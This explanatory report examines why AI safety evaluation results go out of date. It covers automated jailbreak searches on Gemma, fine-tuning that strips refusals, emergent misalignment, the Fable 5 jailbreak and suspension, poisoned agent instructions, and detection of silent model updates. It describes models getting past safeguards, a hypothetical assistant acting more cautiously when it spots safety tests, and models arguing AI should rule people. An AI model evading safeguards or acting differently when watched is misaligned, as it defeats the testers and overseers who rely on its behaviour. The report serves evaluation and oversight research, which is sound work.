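These studies all reran a fixed set of questions, but an attacker would look for new weaknesses in the new model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) imitated this with an automated search. The program mixes and alters attacks over 200 rounds and keeps the most successful one for each combination of strategy, disguise and type of harm. Mitra ran it three times against each of four generations of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models.

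| Share of attacks that drew a harmful answer | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack overall and Gemma 4 the hardest, but attacks that asked for misinformation worked about seven times as often on Gemma 4 as on Gemma 1. A newsroom and a bank's security team could therefore need opposite advice, even if both look at the same totals.

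Mitra also replayed the attacks found on each generation against the other three, and only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of them drew a harmful answer. A tester who reused the Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen the success rate fall from 19.0 per cent to below 7, although a fresh search on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7 per cent of the time. Most of the old attacks had stopped working, and the new model had different weaknesses that they didn't exploit.

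Attacks found on newer generations rarely worked on Gemma 1 either, so the low rates don't show that Google had repaired the old weaknesses. Each collection of attacks was tailored to the model it was found on. Ordinary harmful requests, not tuned to a particular model, were a better way to detect the deterioration. On a standard set of 400, the success rate rose from 5.2 per cent for Gemma 2 to 11.3 per cent for Gemma 3, though this made the problem look much smaller than the search did.

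Three runs per model are too few for any comparison between two generations to reach the usual standard of statistical significance, and Mitra doesn't claim that any does. A small AI model classified which answers were harmful, and a larger one gave the same verdict on 34 of the 46 it checked. The paper's first version reported much higher success rates because it counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, including harmless ones. The four generations rank in the same order under both definitions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

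### What a little extra training can do

Outsiders rarely know what the developer did in an update, so these comparisons can't show which part of it caused a change. Researchers can identify causes through fine-tuning experiments, in which they give a model a short round of extra training on examples they choose. Customers can also fine-tune some models, so the side effects of fine-tuning matter even when the developer changes nothing.

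In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. After fine-tuning on one of these collections, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to nearly one in three harmful requests, up from about one in twenty, and Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, went from almost none to about one in six. A hospital that fine-tuned Larch on its own appointment letters could weaken the model's refusals even if none of the letters were harmful.

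Deliberate attacks do more damage. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to stop it refusing, using a method that gets past OpenAI's checks on training data. The model refused 9 to 39 per cent of requests for harmful persuasion before the fine-tuning, depending on the category, and at most 2 per cent afterwards.

Extra training can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The resulting model sometimes praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should rule over people, in conversations that weren't about code. It did so in about 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of questions, and the original GPT-4o did so in none.

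Two comparison models stayed well behaved. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on insecure code, but with requests that gave a good reason for it, such as a computer security class. This second model had much the same code and amount of training as the harmful one, so the apparent intention behind the answers seems to have made the difference.

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. It appeared in three families of models and at sizes far smaller than GPT-4o. Some of the models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time.

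These experiments show how further training can change a model's behaviour, but they provide less evidence of how often it does so in practice. A developer that updates Larch would normally include safety examples in the new training and run some tests before release, while a customer who fine-tunes a model may do neither.

### What predicts the size of a shift

These results support the stricter view, on which the size of an update is a doubtful guide to its effects. In the insecure-code experiment, equal amounts of training had opposite results. Version numbers are no more reliable. Between the two GPT models in the agent study, the version number rose by 0.4 and the violation rate more than tripled, while for GLM the version number rose by 0.5 and the rate fell slightly. OpenAI also expected an update to GPT-4o to be subtle, and it was wrong.

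A developer can predict more from the purpose of the training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress, and the responses it was trying to prevent became much less common. Gemini attempted harmful persuasion less often after Google heard about the problem. In both cases the developer could have predicted the direction of the change, if not its exact size. But the purpose of the training is little help in predicting changes in behaviour the developer wasn't trying to change. Training can also succeed at the wrong goal, as when the thumbs-up reward produced answers that users liked.

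How much a result changes also depends on what the test measures. In the 2023 comparison, GPT-4's score on visual puzzles rose by only about 2 points, while the share of opinion questions it would answer fell from 97.6 to 22.1 per cent. A developer can switch a model's willingness to answer on or off with a modest amount of training, but skill at puzzles is harder to add and usually harder to lose. This is consistent with the case for carrying capability results forward more readily than refusal results. The exception is a skill that depends on a habit, such as reasoning step by step, because the skill can seem to disappear if the model loses the habit.

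Two other possible predictors, a redesign and a good starting score, have weaker support. Mitra suggests that Gemma 3 became easier to attack because it was the first Gemma to accept images, and that such a redesign should prompt a full new round of safety tests. That is a sensible precaution, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the safest of the four, so the redesign can't be the whole explanation. In the agent study, GPT and Claude Opus both began with low violation rates, but only Claude's stayed low.

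None of this gives Larch's developer a reliable figure for how often an update makes a model worse. Researchers are more likely to write about a dramatic reversal than about an update that changed nothing, so the published cases probably overstate the typical shift. The agent study is less affected by this problem because it reported all nine of its families, two of which became clearly worse. But even if those nine were a random sample of new models, the true share that become clearly worse on that test could be from about 3 to 60 per cent.

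## Whether an unchanged model stays as safe as it tested

Suppose the hospital avoids updates by pinning larch-2-0310, the snapshot the evaluator tested in March, and the developer never changes those weights. The March result could still mislead the hospital by September. People may have learned how to get more out of the model or get around its refusals. The hospital may have given it new tools or started using it with new patients, and the service may have stored information from past conversations that affects the model's answers.

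### Getting more from the same weights

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its main training. Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, so the paper compares them by expressing each improvement as the multiple of training compute that would have produced it, much as Anthropic did with effective compute.

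| Technique | Gain on the benchmarks tested | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a web browser | More than 13x | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Training it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20x | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | More than 9x | None | 10x |
| Generating 100 answers and having a second model choose the best | More than 26x | About 0.05% | 200x |

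Each of these gains exceeds the fourfold rise that once required Anthropic to do a full assessment. But each gain applies to particular benchmarks, whereas extra training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so a test of a 2026 model should already include much of what these techniques add.

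New techniques can still appear after a test. Let s(m) be the model's success rate on a dangerous task when someone uses method m. If T is the set of methods the tester tried and M is the set that anyone will ever try, then:

max s(m) over T ≤ max s(m) over M

The left-hand side is the lower bound that Bowen and colleagues described. It stays fixed after the test ends, while other people keep trying new methods.

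A test can also miss an ability by chance. If Larch completes a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts, a tester who runs the task ten times has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no successes, while one who runs it 100 times is almost certain to see at least one.

### More computing power at run time

The simplest way to get better results from a model is to let it work for longer. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model reads and writes during a task. Until late 2025, this limit seldom mattered much in cyber tests, because most models soon got stuck and extra tokens added cost without helping.

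AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute ran with the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. Newer models gained more than older ones from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60, which many attackers could afford.

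AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. If s₀ is the success rate with a budget of b₀ tokens and k is the gain from each doubling, the rate with b tokens is roughly:

s(b) = s₀ + k · log₂(b / b₀)

For example, suppose a model succeeds on 20 per cent of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and gains 5 points with each doubling. At 50 million tokens it would succeed on about 42 per cent. Each time the price of a token halves, a person with a fixed budget can buy twice as many tokens and so gains another 5 points from an unchanged model. These gains must eventually stop, since no success rate can exceed 100 per cent, and many level off well before that.

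AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts such gains into task length by estimating the longest cyber task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. When Larch's developer calculated its safety margin, it allowed for better elicitation to multiply the model's task length by 1.5. A sevenfold increase like the best models' would take Larch from two hours to 14, well past the eight-hour threshold, without a new version or technique.

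The effect extends to some tasks outside cyber, but not all. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models with much larger budgets on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, along with AISI's data from two cyber tests. Each model could summarise its earlier work when it ran short of space, and submit up to 999 answers. In one condition the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other it had to judge for itself. Scores in mathematics, expert knowledge and work at a computer terminal kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

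AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work. Someone attacking a computer system often finds out immediately whether a step worked, while someone trying to make a biological weapon may have to wait days for a laboratory result. If AISI is right, a finding that a model can't carry out a cyberattack may go out of date sooner than a similar finding about laboratory work.

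### New attacks and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Tests of safeguards are open-ended in the same way. Suppose experts spend 300 hours trying to break Larch's refusals and fail. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about one per 100 hours (3 divided by 300). If equally skilled outsiders then spend 10,000 hours trying, the test result is compatible with as many as 100 successes.

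Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for cyberdefence work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company, government bodies and outside firms spent thousands of hours before the release trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous cyber abilities, but Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually.

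By 12 June, researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. That day the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier.

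Anthropic considered the weakness narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had got Fable to do routine defensive work that its filters were blocking only as a precaution. It warned that a general standard of recalling models over such a weakness would halt nearly all new releases.

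The government took a more serious view. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Officials also complained that Anthropic had been slow to respond, which a source close to the company denied. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks.

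Public evidence about the technique favours Anthropic, which named the models that could do the same things. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not even published the order. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the answer, and the government's worry didn't depend only on what Amazon had found. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so a broad enough jailbreak would give any Fable user the abilities that Anthropic reserved for trusted partners. The two sides disagreed about how much a narrow weakness, found within three days, should raise the estimated chance that a broad one exists.

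The testers' original finding still held, because they had looked for a universal jailbreak and nobody had reported one by 30 June. But it reflected only a certain amount of effort, and anyone who read it as "Fable 5 can't be jailbroken" would have been wrong within days. The repair also made some older results obsolete. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so some programmers who choose Fable 5 now get another model's answer.

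### New tools, users and scale

The hospital can also make its own test results obsolete by changing what Larch can do. In March, Larch could only write text. If the hospital lets it read web pages, attackers can try prompt injection, which the March test didn't include. If the hospital then lets Larch cancel appointments, each mistake can do more harm, even if Larch makes mistakes no more often than before. A mistake that used to produce a misleading sentence can now make a patient miss an operation.

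A change in who uses the service can alter its failure rate even if the rate for every group stays the same. Let w be the share of harmful requests that comes from each group, and r the share of that group's harmful requests that Larch answers. The overall rate is:

R = Σ w · r

Suppose Larch answers 2 per cent of harmful requests in English and 20 per cent of those in Polish. If 1 per cent of harmful requests are in Polish, R is about 2.2 per cent. If the hospital opens a clinic in a Polish-speaking district and the share rises to 30 per cent, R becomes 7.4 per cent, and Larch no longer meets the 95 per cent pass mark. Larch fails whenever the Polish share is above one in six. The hospital can foresee this by keeping a separate result for each group and reweighting the results as its patients change.

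Rare faults are more likely to appear as use grows. A fault that occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000 has about a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 500 conversations. At 20,000 conversations a week, the hospital should expect about ten cases a year.

Changes outside the model can also make a known weakness less important. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks measures what an attacker gains over the tools already available. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been rated severe. Today the same output from the same model would score zero for capability gain, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

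### Systems that learn or remember

In all these cases the evaluator could at least have returned to the original weights and tested them again. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers systems where this isn't possible. At present, developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it. Under continual learning, the weights would keep changing as people used the model, so from the first day it would begin to differ from the version that an institute tested.

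The article describes an invented coding assistant called CodeBot, which learns from whether users accept its suggestions and becomes less safe without any attacker or careless developer. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, and it gradually gets better at exploiting them. Other users, most with legitimate reasons, object when it refuses a request, so it learns that complying usually satisfies people and refuses less often. It might also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one.

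Testing CodeBot continuously could make matters worse, since it might learn from the tests. An evaluator could avoid this by copying the current weights, turning off learning in the copy, and deleting the copy after the test. The copy would stay fixed during the test, but the result would apply to the live system only until that system learned something that affected its safety.

The article suggests limiting how far a system may move from its tested state and requiring a new evaluation when it moves further. It also suggests logging what the system learns and separating the parts that learn from those responsible for safe behaviour. None of these ideas is fully developed. Setting a limit on movement requires a measure of distance that predicts behaviour, which researchers don't have even for ordinary updates. The article expresses hope that developers will eventually be able to check whether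 the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, but the tools for this don't exist yet.

Memory is different because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it looks the name up. The Oxford article treats this as a much smaller problem, because someone can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. That is a good argument that memory is easier to repair, but memory still makes the system in use differ from the one tested. If Larch keeps notes on each patient, 10,000 patients will be using 10,000 slightly different systems, and the March evaluator tested one with no notes.

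An experiment by Roesner and Kohno shows that a stored instruction can outlast the conditions that produced it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up, in which one AI agent rewrote another's instructions to improve its scores. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks that involved websites with unverified security certificates. In response, the first agent added a standing instruction to skip the check that confirms a website's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

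The researchers poisoned the tasks deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by accident. Pu and colleagues also cite work in which an agent's accumulated experience weakened its safety without such interference, and work in which planted memories redirected an agent's later actions. They add that there is little evidence on whether repairs last once a system resumes adapting.

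According to the Oxford article, continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models by January 2026 and was probably still some way off. Memory, however, is already a common product feature, and Pu and colleagues wrote in October that systems built around large models increasingly make lasting changes to their own prompts, memories and tools. Agents that also change how they improve themselves are still found mainly in research. For most services today, an evaluator can still test fixed weights but should also test the system with realistic memories, including some that a hostile user might have planted.

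### Safeguards that improve after release

An unchanged model can also become safer in use. The same weights were harder to misuse in July than in June, at least by Amazon's method, because Anthropic had changed the classifier used with them. Anthropic also started a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. If a developer fixes reported jailbreaks quickly, the time outsiders spend attacking its model helps the developer as well as the attackers.

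Developers have become better at building safeguards. AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models but several hours in later generations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The testers could still bypass the protections of every system they tested.

Later changes can also make a service less strict. Anthropic plans to refine the Fable 5 classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests, which could let some harmful ones through. A developer's fixes also reach only the copies it runs itself. Someone who has stolen a model's weights, or downloaded an openly available model, can run it without the filters. The developer can't protect those copies as new attacks accumulate.

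### Which results last longest

A demonstration that a snapshot can do something dangerous stays valid longest, because the method that worked will still work on the same weights. But the finding may matter less as other tools gain the same ability, as with Log4Shell.

A model that fails at a dangerous task can also keep failing for a long time if more effort no longer helps. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), testers found that one model had run out of tokens on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cyber tasks. But when they used the recorded runs to simulate different token budgets, much larger budgets brought almost no improvement. A simulation is weaker evidence than a new test with more tokens, though this result is consistent with AISI's finding that many older models soon got stuck.

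McFadyen and colleagues caution that scores can also stop rising because of the test itself, for example if it handles long tasks badly or gives the model too few chances to correct its mistakes. An evaluator who wants a negative result to stay valid should therefore publish the whole curve of scores against token budget and try more than one way of using the tokens. If the curve levels off far below the threshold each way, the developer can reasonably rely on the result for that snapshot for many months. If the curve was still rising when the test stopped, the result may already understate what a determined user can do with the model.

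Refusal rates and other measures of behaviour stay valid only as long as the model's users, tools and memory resemble those in the test. Results about resistance to attack usually go out of date soonest, because one person can find an attack that works and publish it within a day.

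## Whether the model being served is the model that was tested

The hospital has pinned larch-2-0310, but it uses Larch over the internet and never sees the weights. To confirm that the March result applies to the model its patients use, it needs a test report that names a fixed snapshot, a way to call that snapshot, and evidence that the responses come from it. It has the first two, because the report names larch-2-0310 and the developer still offers it, but it has only the developer's assurance that the responses come from that snapshot.

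### A scorecard for the chain of custody

In *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall call these links a chain of custody, like the records of who handled a piece of evidence before a trial. They looked for the chain at nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also examined seven hosts, which run other developers' models for customers.

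The scorecard has 29 questions, plus four for hosts only. One rater gave all the scores, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them. The scores are based only on what an outsider could find in documents, contract terms and ordinary API responses, so a company that scored zero on a question may still keep internal records. The nine providers earned 44 per cent of the available points on average. Meta scored lowest, with 8 out of 37, and OpenAI scored highest, with 23.

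| What an outsider could find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results given as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently reach | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to verify that a response comes from the tested snapshot | 0 of 9 |
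| The snapshot behind the company's own chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Eight of the nine keep a changelog, but they use it mostly to record launches and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how existing versions behave, and two flag changes that matter for safety.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is among the best-documented models in the sample. OpenAI published a forty-page system card with safety scores for models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. But customers request snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't link the two sets of names. The Future of Life Institute listed OpenAI as having run its final tests on the released version, so the scores may well describe that snapshot, but a customer can't confirm this from the card.

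DeepSeek has offered deepseek-chat since May 2024 and, over 19 months, served ten releases under that name. It recorded them in its release notes, so they were not silent updates, which Abraham and Bucknall define as changes in behaviour that a provider doesn't publicly tie to a named version and date. But a safety result for "deepseek-chat" means little without a date, because the name alone doesn't identify which release was tested.

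Anthropic came closest to a complete chain. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company says it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give this only partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to describe what a model might do, but that score may not come from the snapshot customers use.

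The zero for verifying responses depends on how strictly one reads the question of whether an outsider can match the model in the API to a published evaluation. On a lenient reading, a customer could do this for Opus 4.7 by comparing identifiers. Abraham and Bucknall want a public way to check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind a response are the ones the developer tested. The identifier returned with a response is only the provider's own statement, and they found no provider that let outsiders check it.

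### What a content hash proves

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single digit of the weights changes the hash, and finding two different files with the same hash is practically impossible. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash in March can request the same version in September.

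Abraham and Bucknall write that the evaluator can then verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested. This is true of the package Replicate stores, but customers can't see which package Replicate's computers load, so they still have to trust the company to run the version it names. The hash also doesn't cover anything outside the package, such as the hardware or a filter that another company adds.

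A hash does not show that a host has packaged the developer's model faithfully. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that Replicate's version of Meta's Llama-3 70B gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had published. Customers could have used a hash to confirm that they were getting the same version every time, but not that it behaved like Meta's.

A provider could in principle attach a mathematical proof to each response, showing which weights produced it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for a busy service. *DiFR* (2025) develops another approach, in which an auditor with a trusted copy of the weights repeats a request with the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices,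 and compares the answers token by token. This could link a particular response to particular weights, but the hospital has neither the weights nor the seed.

### How answers change under one identifier

The same weights can give different answers depending on how a provider runs them. A provider may store the weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization, to save memory and computing power. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model. It serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same model without publishing the precision.

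Filters and instructions differ too. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 snapshot may block more requests on Azure. xAI's Grok ran with altered system prompts on the social network X in three incidents in 2025. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

Sometimes a provider redirects a model identifier to a different version. In its May 2025 announcement *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google told developers that requests for the 25 March preview now went to the 6 May version and that they didn't need to do anything. Google disclosed the change, but the dated name no longer led to the model from that date. According to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, requests for the May version later went to gemini-2.5-pro,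 the name of the full release. If so, anyone who then requested the May preview by name would have received a different model from the one Kowal and colleagues tested for harmful persuasion.

#### Three faults at Anthropic

A provider can also change its model's answers by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year.

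One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. Starting on 5 August, it affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers then increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users whose requests had gone to the wrong server were likely to have their next message sent there too. On Amazon's Bedrock service the share never exceeded 0.18 per cent, so a customer who tested Sonnet 4 there would probably not have noticed the fault.

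Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The remaining fault appeared when Anthropic tried to fix a rounding problem, in which parts of its system calculated at different levels of precision and sometimes picked different tokens as the most likely to come next. The fix exposed a fault in the software that prepares Claude's code for Google's chips. This fault sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results.

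Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

Anthropic described poorer answers rather than weaker refusals, but a similar fault could affect safety. If 16 per cent of Larch's requests reached faulty servers, where the model refused 78 per cent of harmful requests instead of 98 per cent, the overall refusal rate would be 94.8 per cent, just below the 95 per cent pass mark. Patients whose requests kept going to a faulty server would be using a model that answers more than one in five harmful requests.

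### Detecting a change from outside

The hospital can't inspect the developer's servers, but it can compare Larch's responses over time. Responses can differ even when the model hasn't changed, because word selection is usually partly random and other customers' requests on the same server can slightly alter the calculations. Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests to determine whether two sets of responses differ by more than chance would explain.

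#### Comparing samples of answers

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, needs only the text of the answers. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects an average of ten answers per prompt from both the service and a trusted reference. For an open model, the reference can be a copy that the tester runs. For a closed model like Larch, it has to be an earlier sample from the same service.

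The tester then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. Let A(P, P) be the average count for two answers from the reference, A(Q, Q) for two from the service, and A(P, Q) for one from each. The distance between the two samples is:

D = A(P, P) + A(Q, Q) − 2 · A(P, Q)

If the model hasn't changed, all three averages should be about the same and D should be close to zero. Suppose two March answers from Larch agree at 12 positions on average, two September answers at 13, and a March and a September answer at only 8. Then D is 12 + 13 − (2 × 8), or 9. To check whether chance could produce a D this large, the tester shuffles the March and September labels many times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

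At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. Gao and colleagues also used it on 31 commercial endpoints (each one provider's offer of one model) that served Llama models in the summer of 2024. They set the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent and accepted an endpoint if it matched Meta's weights at either precision.

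The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, far more than false alarms would explain. Perplexity ran four of them, Amazon three, Groq two, and Fireworks AI and Replicate one each. On one task, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit on a single set of prompts cost at most a dollar. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. He and his colleagues disclosed his connection to the company and didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

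*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) casts more doubt on the method. In its experiments on smaller models, the detection rate for quantization stayed below 20 per cent and was usually close to 5 per cent, no better than raising alarms at random. It also reports large distances between copies of the same model, apparently because providers run it with different software. An alarm may therefore mean only that a host uses different software from the tester.

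#### Tracking log probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities. These contain far more information than the chosen token alone, because they can shift slightly while the chosen token stays the same.

Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. They repeat this several times at each of two dates. Let aᵢ be the average log probability of candidate i at the earlier date, bᵢ its average at the later one, and n the number of candidates. The test statistic is:

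S = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Shuffling the dates shows how large S would be by chance. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

If the hospital checked every hour with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would get about 440 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. To limit false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues counted only jumps to at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average when they monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open models, but most of the endpoints served open models. They detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

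Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also needs log probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned.

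#### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from the text alone. They use border inputs, prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. Customers can often set a model's temperature, which controls how much randomness it uses. If the gap between the two tokens' scores is δ and the temperature is T, and no other token comes close, the model picks the leading one with probability:

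p = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T))

At a temperature of 0.01 and a gap of 0.001, p is about 52 per cent, so the model gives each answer roughly half the time. If an update widens the gap to 0.05, p rises to more than 99 per cent and the model almost always gives the same answer. At a temperature of 1, the same update would move p only from 50 to 51 per cent, and a tester would need thousands of samples to notice.

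In practice, the method works as follows:

1. Set the temperature to zero, send a large number of very short prompts three times each, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Choose five of these border inputs and send each one 50 times to record how often each answer appears.
3. At every later check, send each of the five three times and compare the answers with the record.

When a prompt has two equally likely answers, three responses to it will all match a quarter of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. If the prompts behave independently, the chance of this happening with all five is about 1 in 1,000. Using several prompts therefore prevents most false alarms. The researchers also required a shift to last at least four days before they counted it as a change.

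Researchers found border inputs on 73 to 78 per cent of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's changelog entry for 29 January 2026, when the company began sending requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice the size. A customer who missed that entry could have kept using the old name and citing the old test results.

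| Method | What the service must return | Hourly checks for a year | Score on small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers of about 50 tokens | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | One visible token | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The figures come from two versions of a benchmark that the inventors of the two cheaper methods built, so the gap between 0.92 and 0.90 means little. Most of the benchmark's changes are also very small, and it leaves out quantization and watermarks, which Model Equality Testing detected well in its own trials.

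### Why an alarm is not a safety result

All three methods test whether a model's responses have changed, not whether it has become more dangerous. Chauvin and colleagues' method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. One of their 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the service converted tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with differences in accuracy on programming tasks and found only a moderate link (R² = 0.39). Nobody has shown that a larger change in the reply to "x" means a larger change in refusals.

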